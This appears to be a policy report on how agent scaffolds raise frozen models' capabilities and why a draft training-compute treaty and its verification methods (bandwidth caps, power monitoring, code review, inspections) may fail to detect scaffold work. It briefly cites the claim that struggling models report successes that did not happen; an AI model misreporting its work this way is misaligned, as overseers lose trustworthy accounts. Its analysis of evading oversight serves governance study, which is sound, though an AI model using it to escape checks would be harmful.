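# Agent Scaffolds and Tool Access: Capability Gains Without a Training Run

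## Models, scaffolds and limits on AI development

In artificial intelligence, a scaffold is the software that gives a trained model instructions, tools, memory and a loop to work in. Most AI products that write code or operate a web browser consist of one or a few models and a good deal of ordinary software around them. Programmers can rewrite that software without changing the model, and a better version often lets the same model finish tasks it previously failed. Governments that want to limit dangerous AI have often focused on training, because training a large model takes an enormous number of chips and only a few organisations can pay for them. But a government might permit a model because its training used relatively little computing power, and somebody might then write a scaffold that lets the model do what the government wanted to prevent.

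### What training changes and what use leaves alone

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, a neural network, in which layers of simple processing nodes are joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the strengths of these connections. During training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its output. The network receives text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word.

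Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the same weights using narrower material. Developers may use worked examples from one field, such as radiology, or reward outputs that human raters prefer or that a computer can check. Further training of this kind on extra data is called fine-tuning.

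Once training ends, the model can be run to produce output, which is called inference. When somebody asks for a travel plan, the model produces an itinerary, and its weights don't change. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model alone has no memory between calls and no loop. It answers one prompt and stops.

A frozen model's weights stay fixed while the software around it changes, but its behaviour can still vary a great deal. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of AI agents, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out that one frozen model adapts to the instructions, examples, retrieved documents and tool descriptions in its input. If a user pastes a company's style guide into the prompt, for example, the output will tend to follow it. A scaffold works entirely by controlling what goes into the model and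 processing what comes out.

### One coding task, step by step

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to a coding agent that runs on its Claude models, gives the example of a programmer typing "fix the failing tests" into a terminal. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how OpenAI's rival product, Codex, works internally. The two products differ in detail but do the job in much the same way.

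The scaffold always adds those four words to a much longer text before sending them to the model. Codex includes general instructions for the particular model, which folders the agent may write to, when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. The programmer's request comes last. Claude Code similarly includes a file named CLAUDE.md, where a team records its project's conventions.

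The prompt also lists the available tools, with a name, a description and the required format for requests to each. One of the Codex tools is a shell, which runs commands on the computer. The model produces only text, so it cannot run anything itself, but it can write a structured request to run the test suite. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result, such as three failures with their error messages, to the end of the prompt.

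The scaffold then calls the model again with the longer prompt. The output may be a request to search for the source file behind the error, followed in later rounds by requests to read and edit that file. The loop continues as long as the output is a tool request and stops when it is an ordinary message to the user. A single instruction from the programmer can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The scaffold creates the impression of one continuous worker, which in Codex it does by sending the conversation so far back to the model on every call.

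That history cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When the conversation gets too long, both products replace it with a summary, which can lose early details. Claude Code also keeps a file of notes meant to outlast the session, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, at the start of the next one. If the tests failed because of an odd date format, for example, a note about it makes the next session better at this project. The system has learned something in the everyday sense, but no training has happened, since the only change is a new line in a text file.

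The last step in Anthropic's example is to run the tests again. The result comes from the computer, so it adds a check that does not depend on the model's own account of its work. De Macedo (2026) emphasizes this kind of checking in *What makes a harness a harness*. He argues that models in difficulty tend to report successes that did not happen, that telling them not to is the weakest control, and that ordinary code that inspects the state of the files works better. Some checks are for safety. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, and in one mode a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

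For a bigger job, the scaffold can start subagents, which are additional agents that each take a piece of the work. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, lists finding the fault, writing the fix and verifying it as typical pieces. In Claude Code, a subagent has its own context window and returns only a summary, so the main history stays short. Using subagents requires extra coordination and communication.

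### What counts as a scaffold

The people who build these systems acknowledge that their terminology is inconsistent. Hugging Face's glossary uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (its instructions, tool descriptions and managed context) and "harness" for the code that calls the model, carries out its tool requests and decides when to stop. According to the same glossary, product makers often use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Here, "scaffold" means everything except the model.

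Guo and colleagues write the broad version as a formula, in which an agent is a pair ⟨M, H⟩. M is one or more models, and H is the harness, which has six parts: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a store for files and state, and a layer for verification and governance. The notation is useful because it shows that H can change while M stays fixed, as happens in the experiments that matter most for this subject.

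How much software H covers is less settled. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, defines a scaffold very broadly, as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. A ten-line script that asks a model the same question five times and keeps the most common answer would qualify. De Macedo's definition requires four things: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a tool interface to an outside environment; active management of the context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The script has no such loop, so a regulator who adopted this definition would miss it. The broader definition would cover a large share of all software that now includes AI.

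Sources agree more on the boundary between scaffolding and training. AISafety.info says scaffolding does not typically include code that alters a model's internals. The course provider BlueDot Impact makes the same distinction, and de Macedo describes the harness as engineering around the model and says it requires no fine-tuning.

### Why regulators count training compute

Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Even at full rated speed, about ten thousand of these chips would therefore need a year to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks,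 and Safeguards*.

Governments have used these totals to set legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Training compute is attractive as a measure partly because anyone with the plan for a training run can calculate it before the model exists. A run that will cost millions of dollars has to be planned, and the plan fixes the size of the model and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so a model with 500 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Compute is also visible from outside, because a cloud company that rents out the chips can tell how many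 ran and for how long without seeing the model's design or training data. Heim and Koessler add that the measure is cheap, and that it spares small firms because only rich organisations reach the threshold.

They also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it gets a weaker, less risky model and so gains little. This argument holds for a given architecture and training algorithm. Scaffolds weaken it because it covers only the model as it leaves training, not ability that other software adds later. BlueDot Impact concludes that the more users can add after release, the less accurately training compute indicates capability.

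Heim and Koessler knew that models can be enhanced after pre-training, but still recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the total and measuring again for every modified version would be a heavy burden. They treat compute as "a very crude proxy" for risk, using it as a first filter to select models that evaluators then test with the enhancements applied. That is a sensible use of a crude measure. The crudeness matters more when a rule uses compute to decide what anyone may build, as in one draft treaty that would cap training runs at a fixed number of FLOP. Such a rule is an input-based prohibition, triggered by what goes into making an AI system regardless of what the system can do.

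### Limits on capability

A red line, by contrast, is a level of capability that a law, treaty or company policy forbids AI systems to reach. Campaigners also use the term for forbidden uses. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, proposes categorical bans on certain AI behaviors and on building AI for certain purposes. The Inter-Parliamentary Union lists the usual candidates: offensive cyber capabilities, help for non-experts in making biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation that undermines democratic processes, and highly autonomous systems beyond human control.

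Red lines, unlike FLOP totals, specify the capabilities people fear, but it is hard to measure whether a model has crossed one. A capability test needs a model that is at least partly trained, so it comes late, and developers can sometimes tune a model to a particular benchmark. The result also depends on the testers' scaffold. A model that fails a hacking test with a plain prompt may pass it with a debugger and two hundred attempts, and it is then unclear which result the law should use.

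Some proposals use both compute and capability as triggers. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from IDAIS, a series of international meetings of AI scientists, calls for registration of models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". In practice, a limit on inputs such as compute is often a proxy for a capability limit that nobody can yet check in time. How good a proxy it is depends on how much capability can come from sources other than training.

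### Gains that do not come from the base model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts these other sources into three main kinds.

Inference gain comes from spending more computation while the model runs, either on longer reasoning or on many attempts in parallel. One cited technique brought Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The gain also depends on training. Earlier models benefited little from extra computation, and reinforcement learning, the reward-based kind of post-training, made later ones better at using it.

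Systems gain comes from what people add after standard training, such as tools, elaborate prompts or teams of agents. The paper's main example is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. Goemans and colleagues stress that this kind of gain spreads easily. Building a complicated scaffold takes expertise and some inference compute, but anyone can copy the method once it is public.

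Asset gain comes from restricted resources that the model's developers and testers did not have, such as classified pathogen data or a government's private stock of undisclosed software flaws. It is very hard to estimate from outside and applies only to the few actors who hold such assets.

Real systems mix the three kinds of gain. An agent that hunts for software flaws needs tools to recognise one (systems gain) and a lot of computation to search through code and try out exploits (inference gain). A control loop that calls a model two hundred times is both software and a decision to spend more on computation, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them produced the gain.

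The taxonomy is also awkward because systems gain, as Goemans and colleagues define it, includes fine-tuning for a narrow use. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is training, though usually a small amount. The grouping is reasonable for their purpose, because downstream users do both fine-tuning and scaffolding, and the original developer can't foresee either very well. But the difference matters for a rule about inputs, because fine-tuning involves a training run, which a law can at least name and an inspector might find, while writing a scaffold doesn't. This report therefore uses "scaffold" only for software that leaves the weights unchanged, and counts any fine-tuning as training.

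One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, and Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations did use models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as generally available models improve, more people can reach dangerous results, even if the highest capability stays with the best models. The reply is fair, but it leaves open how much a scaffold can add to a model that doesn't change. A treaty that stopped training would leave the world with such models.

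The first question in each case is whether a scaffold can take a permitted model across a red line without further training. Researchers can test this by holding the weights fixed, changing the software and measuring the result. The second question is whether a rule can cover building the scaffold. Lawmakers would have to define that work and decide who needs a licence for it, and inspectors would need a way to detect it. There may be no cluster of chips to look for, and some of the software is already public. For example, OpenAI publishes the source code of its Codex command-line agent on GitHub.

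## A draft treaty that limits training but not scaffolds

At least one input-based prohibition on AI development exists as a complete draft treaty, so its effect on scaffolds can be worked out clause by clause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Its authors belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. MIRI announced the draft on 18 November 2025.

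The treaty would set up a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence. The draft defines this as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until somebody knows how to build one safely, which the authors think could take decades. Meanwhile, people could keep using the AI they already have. The authors admit that no government is ready to sign, and they call their numbers best guesses.

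### The thresholds and the reasons for them

| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model made before the treaty | above 10^23 FLOP | banned |
| Training below those limits | above 10^22 FLOP | needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Small training runs | below 10^22 FLOP | no oversight |
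| Owning a cluster of AI chips | above 16 H100-equivalents | owner must declare it and keep it in a monitored facility |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The paper estimates that a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident. Anyone attempting a banned run on undeclared chips has to wait two years or gather a larger cluster, which inspectors are more likely to find.

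For a monitored run, the developer hands over the training code and gives the coalition's technical body access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing before it starts. The run may use only techniques on an approved list.

The ban starts at a tenth of the compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times the threshold compute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the usual reason for counting compute, that capability tests come too late, but admits that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake.

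Another reason for a low limit is that the team expects a treaty to take a year or two. It relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would reach roughly the capability that had required 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is more than twice the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. The team thinks the recent trend is faster than that, and it calls its threshold a gamble.

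MIRI also acknowledges that computation spent after pre-training or while a model runs has an uncertain effect. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, later found that running a model for longer brings diminishing returns and concluded that it does not completely undermine the thresholds. However, that analysis compares amounts of inference and doesn't isolate the effect of scaffolds.

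The draft also lets people keep using older models, however much compute went into them. The authors counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. They see no feasible way to stop people from running the many that have open weights, so they limit only how much further training anyone may do. A scaffold builder could therefore start from a model that nobody would be allowed to train again.

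### What the articles do to a team that never trains

Suppose five programmers downloaded DeepSeek-R1 before the treaty took effect. The model has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes and fit in the memory of a dozen H100s. Article V lets owners leave a cluster of that size undeclared, provided they don't network it with other chips to get past the limit or use it for prohibited training. The programmers spend a year giving the model tools, a memory and checking loops without changing its weights.

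Article IV doesn't affect the programmers, because it limits training runs, which Article II defines as processes that optimise an AI's parameters. The year's work counts as zero FLOP, however long the model ran while they tested their loops. They also had a computer try thousands of prompts and keep the best, and a strict inspector might object that the definition covers "other search/learning methods" besides the usual gradient-based ones. The objection probably fails, because that search optimises text, and the draft describes parameters as specifications of how information moves through a neural network, such as weights.

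Another clause in Article II presumes that unauthorised AI development aims at superintelligence if it also violates the limits in Article IV. Since the programmers stay within those limits, an accuser would have to prove that they were aiming at superintelligence.

A rule on scaffolds would most naturally belong in Article VIII, which restricts research. The article is meant to stop better algorithms from raising capabilities while training compute stays the same. One precedent cited for controlling knowledge is the American arms-export rules that held back encryption software until 1996. Paragraph 1(a) restricts improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute required. The other listed items concern distributed training, chip manufacture and chip design. None of these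 items covers a better control loop. The article also encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, which would include much commercial scaffold work.

The commentary on Article VIII is much broader than paragraph 1(a). Scher and colleagues write there that the ban has to cover all research that might increase what AIs can do, including advances in the algorithms used in inference. Code that decides when to call a model again, and with what input, is arguably an inference algorithm. Under the commentary, the ban would therefore cover the five programmers' work, which paragraph 1(a) leaves out.

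A lawyer could try to close this gap by arguing that the listed items are only examples, because the article's opening restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" and introduces the list with "includes". The coalition can also change which research is restricted. Its Director-General may do so immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China agree to keep it.

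An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is worded differently. Paragraph 1(a) restricts improvements in "the methods used to create frontier models", which Article II defines to exclude "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". The paragraph also mentions the efficiency of "deployment, or use", but this does not cover scaffolds because it applies only to improvements in the defined methods. A new training method that made models cheaper to run would be restricted, but a new prompt would not. The list in this version is also closed, so research is restricted only if it meets one of the stated conditions.

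Under the web version, the five programmers are clearly not in violation. The November draft keeps the definition, which excludes prompting, but paragraph 1(a) no longer uses the defined term. The programmers could still cite the definition as evidence of what the drafters meant, and a prosecutor could cite the notes against them. Negotiators would have to settle the question in the treaty's text.

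Article I, the broadest clause, forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", which would include a scaffold that made an old model superintelligent. Other countries could then respond under Article XII, with military force as a last resort. But the definition of superintelligence sets an extremely high bar. A system that could break into a power grid, or guide a novice through making a pathogen, would cross the usual red lines long before it could destroy humanity. Article I also forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, but only "as described in this Agreement", and the articles that describe them don't mention scaffolds. The authors could fairly answer that they set out to prevent superintelligence, and that lesser dangers need other rules.

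The drafters partly foresaw the problem. Their notes to Article XIII mention that new prompting methods could make an old AI perform much better on a critical test, and that the technical body has reason to watch for this. The article lets that body demand tests of models trained under the treaty's limits. DeepSeek-R1 isn't one of them, though anyone can download its weights and test it. If the tests showed dangerous capabilities, the body could propose new thresholds, but a lower training threshold wouldn't affect a model that already exists. A lower chip limit would make a large model harder to run unobserved, but the drafters already expect a limit of sixteen to be difficult to enforce.

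### What inspectors could check

Governments could amend Article VIII to name scaffolds, but inspectors would then have to find the people who build them, and nearly all of the draft's physical checks begin with chips. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

In April 2026 the team tightened the definition of a cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how someone could hide thousands of chips in small groups and train one model across them over the internet. The new definition therefore also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. The team estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secret training and requires five times as many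 sites. The definition still excludes the five programmers' dozen chips, which have 960 gigabytes. They need the chips only to run the model, and can write the scaffold, a set of text files, on a laptop.

Article VII allows much closer monitoring inside a declared facility, with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices on the chips. The stated aim is to detect prohibited uses "such as large-scale AI training".

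A treaty could limit training without limiting use by capping the bandwidth between machines. When many machines train a model together, they have to keep exchanging the corrections that each has calculated for the weights. Machines that only run a model can work separately and exchange little more than text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines. Generating images, the most demanding of the ordinary uses they tested, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second once the model had loaded. A cap of one megabyte a second would therefore allow all of these uses but make training impractically slow. DiLoCo, a training method designed to communicate less, reduced the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes,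 but they concluded that the cap would still be effective against it.

This is encouraging for a ban on training, although the authors say that their small prototype lacks realism. The cap does not limit scaffold work, because it is designed to let inference through. An agent rewriting its own tools sends and receives a modest amount of text, like an agent answering customers' emails.

Power measurements have a similar limitation, which *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) demonstrates. 

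The researchers tested five workloads that follow the rhythm of training without training anything. Three detection rules classed all five as training in at least 97% of the recordings. One of the five was ordinary inference with requests arriving in regular waves. A scaffold that calls its model in regular batches might also be misclassified as training, but an inspector who followed up would find no training and clear the site.

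*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks whether the current a chip draws matches the work its operator has declared. The check worked when the inspectors' reference recordings covered every declared workload. When the recordings left one out, the check could fail without raising any extra alarms on declared work, so nobody would notice. Even a perfect version would not catch scaffold improvement, because an operator who declares "inference on DeepSeek-R1" while an agent improves its scaffold has made a true declaration.

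Rerunning declared work comes closer to detecting scaffold work. To repeat a session, an inspector needs a log of the model's inputs and outputs, including tool requests and any code the model wrote. That log would contain the evidence. But the rerun only confirms that the outputs match. A person or program would still have to read the log and judge its content, and the authors want verification methods kept narrow to protect military secrets and users' privacy.

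*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers 28 possible ways to verify a research ban but leaves open which research governments should ban. One is to run classifiers over every prompt, tool call and output on monitored chips. AI companies already screen for some prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything would be much harder. Users might also disguise their work, and the method covers only chips that inspectors know about.

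Another proposal is to have an AI review all code at organisations likely to do restricted research. Scher's example of a violation, code that implements a novel training algorithm, is fairly distinctive. Scaffold code is harder to identify because it reads files, calls a model and runs tests, as a lot of ordinary business software now does. The reviewer would need a rule for telling a forbidden improvement in an agent's control loop from a permitted improvement in a bank's customer service software, and the draft treaty doesn't include one.

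Checks on the model itself would also miss gains that come from scaffolds. Inspectors might allow chips to run only approved models, but a model stays approved whatever software calls it. They might also test models for unexplained gains in capability, but if the programmers keep their scaffold private, a tester who has only the weights will get the same scores as the year before.

The remaining option is to monitor people, and Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment, and auditors inside selected organisations. This is plausible for frontier training because few people can do it. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. Writing a scaffold mostly takes ordinary programming skill, and they cite an estimate of 47 million professional software developers worldwide. No agency could interview them all. Whistleblowers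 would be more useful, because the draft offers them protection and asylum, and a company with hundreds of people working on a forbidden scaffold could hardly count on all of them to keep quiet, though a group of five friends might.

A legal ban would still have some effect without reliable detection, because most companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that criminalisation would reduce frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A ban on scaffold research might be less effective, since the work costs little and is useful in many legal products, but it would probably stop companies from publishing and selling the best general-purpose scaffolds.

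### When the model does the research

The drafters concede in their notes to Article VII that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research that brings superintelligence closer. They accept this difficulty because the AIs of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance that research substantially. Elsewhere they add that once a model can cause catastrophic harm simply by running, governments must control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than their draft contains.

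The premise was already in doubt when the draft came out. In the accompanying post on thresholds, MIRI mentioned anecdotal evidence that AIs were beginning to speed up development significantly inside AI companies, and it thought AIs might carry out frontier research on their own within a couple of years. By June 2026 Scher, the draft's lead author, was planning for such automation. He described frontier companies as working to automate their engineers and researchers, though humans were still important for the time being. He expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

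Scher doesn't measure how much research AIs do, and he notes that nobody has publicly established how much a compute shortage would hold back automated research. Still, a treaty drafted now could not safely rely on the premise from August 2025. A model that can do AI research can also write and test scaffolds, including ones that rewrite themselves, and an inspector who can't see inside the machine would see only inference.

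Scher points out that most AI research currently needs both human experts and compute, so a secret project risks exposure through its staff. Once models can do the experts' work, such a project will need only compute, and inspectors can no longer count on finding it that way. It may not need much compute. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. He calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Those were training innovations, and many others need testing at a much larger scale. Testing a scaffold requires no training run, only enough chips to run the model it is meant for.

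*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reaches a similar conclusion about emergency measures. Its author favours limiting bandwidth and frequently wiping chips' memory to gain time, but sees no fundamental reason why these measures would slow research once AIs can invent new algorithms quickly.

Scher would first try to prevent such models from existing. For example, a treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. He acknowledges that no test can currently establish the most a model can do. The rules would also apply only to new models, and the draft lets people keep the old ones.

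Article VII already contains a drastic remedy if old models turned out to be good enough researchers. It requires owners to switch off their chips when the technical body cannot get sufficient assurance that the chips are free of prohibited activities. At present, the clause mainly guards against hidden training. If governments also prohibited scaffold research and inspectors could not recognise it, the clause could force the shutdown of ordinary AI services that the treaty is meant to preserve.

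## Experiments that improve the scaffold and leave the model fixed

The gap in the draft treaty matters only if scaffolds substantially improve a model that nobody may train further. Experiments on frozen models have produced very different results. In one study a small model went from 5% to 99% on a business task, while in another none of three well-known scaffolds improved on a bare-bones one. The results differ mostly because the experiments compared different things.

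### Why checking helps

Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row and succeeds at each one 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, it finishes the task with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. Now add a check, such as a test suite that runs after every edit, which catches 90% of the errors and lets the agent retry the step once. A step can now succeed on the first try (0.98) or on a retry after a caught error (0.02 × 0.90 × 0.98, about 0.018). The success rate rises to about 99.76% per step and about 79% over 100 steps, although the model is no better at any single attempt. With a check that catches only half of the errors, the agent would finish about 36% of the time.

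The effect grows with task length. Over 1,000 steps, the unchecked agent would succeed about once in 600 million attempts, and the checked agent about once in 11.

Some of these assumptions do not hold in real work. A model that misreads a file format will probably misread it again on the retry, so the errors are not independent. If the model cannot do one of the steps, the whole task fails however good the checks are. Checks also have to be available, and some are slow. Programmers can use compilers and tests that return results in seconds, but a laboratory procedure may take days to show whether it worked.

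### Searching for a better scaffold automatically

Engineers usually find useful checks by reading logs of failed runs and changing the code by hand. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave this job to a coding agent. They describe it as an optimisation problem. M is a frozen model, x is a task, τ is the trajectory that M produces under scaffold H, and r(τ, x) is the score. The search looks for

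H* = arg max over H of E[r(τ, x)],

the scaffold with the highest expected score. The search works like this:

1. Run a few starting scaffolds on a set of practice tasks. Save the code, scores and full trajectories in a folder.
2. Have the coding agent, in this case Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, look through the folder for the reasons that runs failed.
3. Have it write one or more new scaffolds, each a single Python file.
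4. Discard any that don't run. Test the rest on the practice tasks and add their results to the folder.
5. Repeat for about 20 rounds and 60 scaffolds, then score the best ones on the final test.

The process takes a few hours, and reading the trajectories is the important part. On a set of text classification tasks, an agent that saw only earlier code and scores produced scaffolds with a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding written summaries of the runs hardly changed this (34.9%), but access to the full trajectories raised it to 50.0%. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents got good enough. If they are right, existing models could still do this work during a freeze on training.

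The gains were useful but uneven. On unseen classification examples, the best scaffold found by the search reached 48.6% accuracy, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and added less than a quarter as much text. For olympiad-level mathematics, the goal was to find a good way to pick examples from a store of at least 500,000 solved problems. The resulting method raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. Ordinary keyword search alone raised it by 3.4 points.

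The third test, TerminalBench-2, consists of 89 difficult command-line tasks. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a scaffold and to score it, so the result may overstate the scaffold's benefit, although they inspected its code for leaked answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 37.6% with the scaffold from the search and 13.9% with the weakest one on the public leaderboard. No scaffold brought Haiku close to the larger Opus 4.6, which scored 58.0% even with the weakest scaffold listed for it.

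In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model edit its own scaffold without an outside helper. The system first groups failures by cause, so that two runs that timed out for different reasons don't lead to the same fix. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group. The system tests each edit on two sets of tasks and keeps it only if at least one score rises and neither falls.

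Many of the surviving edits are mundane. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote a required script, ran into errors while editing it, and then deleted it. Its new scaffold responds to tool errors with an instruction to create any missing file immediately. MiniMax M2.5 tended to get stuck in long loops, so after 50 tool messages its scaffold now adds an instruction to take the smallest remaining step. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed before and after the search. SWE-bench Verified consists of bug reports from real software projects, and AppWorld consists of chores across simulated apps.

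| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

All nine combinations improved, but the researchers had deliberately started from a minimal scaffold. The second set of tasks was not a fully independent test because scores on it helped determine which edits were kept, even though the models never saw trajectories from it.

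A search for a better scaffold can waste effort on failures that no scaffold will fix. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, suggest a way to identify these failures. The scaffold is at fault if the model identified the right fix but a tool rejected its format or the loop ended before the tests ran. If the tools worked, the information stayed in context and every retry still produced a wrong solution, the model probably lacks the ability, and effort is better spent on other failures.

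The benefit of a scaffold also depends on which model writes it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compared scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself with scaffolds that stronger models wrote for it. The self-written scaffolds raised accuracy by 0.17, and those from stronger models raised it by more. In the most successful scaffolds, the structure of the task was written into code, so the weaker model had less to work out. A strong model can therefore pass some of its ability to a weaker one without training.

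Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turbo Harness*, adjusted the scaffold to each task. On one set of coding problems, this raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 70.7% to 88.0%. Gemini's weights stayed fixed, but the researchers trained a second model, with 9 billion weights, to write the adjustments. Oversight in the draft treaty begins at 10^22 FLOP. The second model would reach that threshold after training on about 185 billion tokens, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Its training set for the coding problems had 50 tasks.

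### More reliable, or able to do more?

An average score does not reveal whether a scaffold helps a model solve new tasks or just solve the old ones more often. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first effect expansion and the second elicitation. To separate them they use pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. They run each of N tasks n times and count the successes, c_i, on task i. Then

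pass@k = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − C(n − c_i, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. If a task has one success in four runs, for instance, three of the six possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1/2.

A scaffold with a higher pass@1 than another can have a lower pass@k at larger k. For example, a scaffold that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% at every k. One that solves every task one time in five scores 20% at k = 1, but it exceeds 50% at k = 4 and reaches 89% at k = 10.

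Kim and colleagues ran the Meta-Harness search with Claude Opus 5 as the builder. They compared the optimised system with a stronger reference that kept the original scaffold, either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning. LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from a description of a case, gave the clearest reversal:

| Model and scaffold | pass@1 | pass@64 |
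|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 18.86% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimised | 44.00% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, original | 27.95% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, optimised | 38.66% | 59% |

With one attempt, the 20B model with an optimised scaffold beats the 120B model with an unoptimised one by 16.05 points. The 120B model overtakes it at 11 attempts and leads by 4 points at 64. That gap is small, only four of the 100 test cases, but the larger model also leads at 64 attempts on the other two classification datasets. With its original scaffold, the 20B model solved 53 of the cases at least once. With the new one, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. The 49 cases account for 21 of the 25 points it gained with one attempt, so the gain was mostly elicitation.

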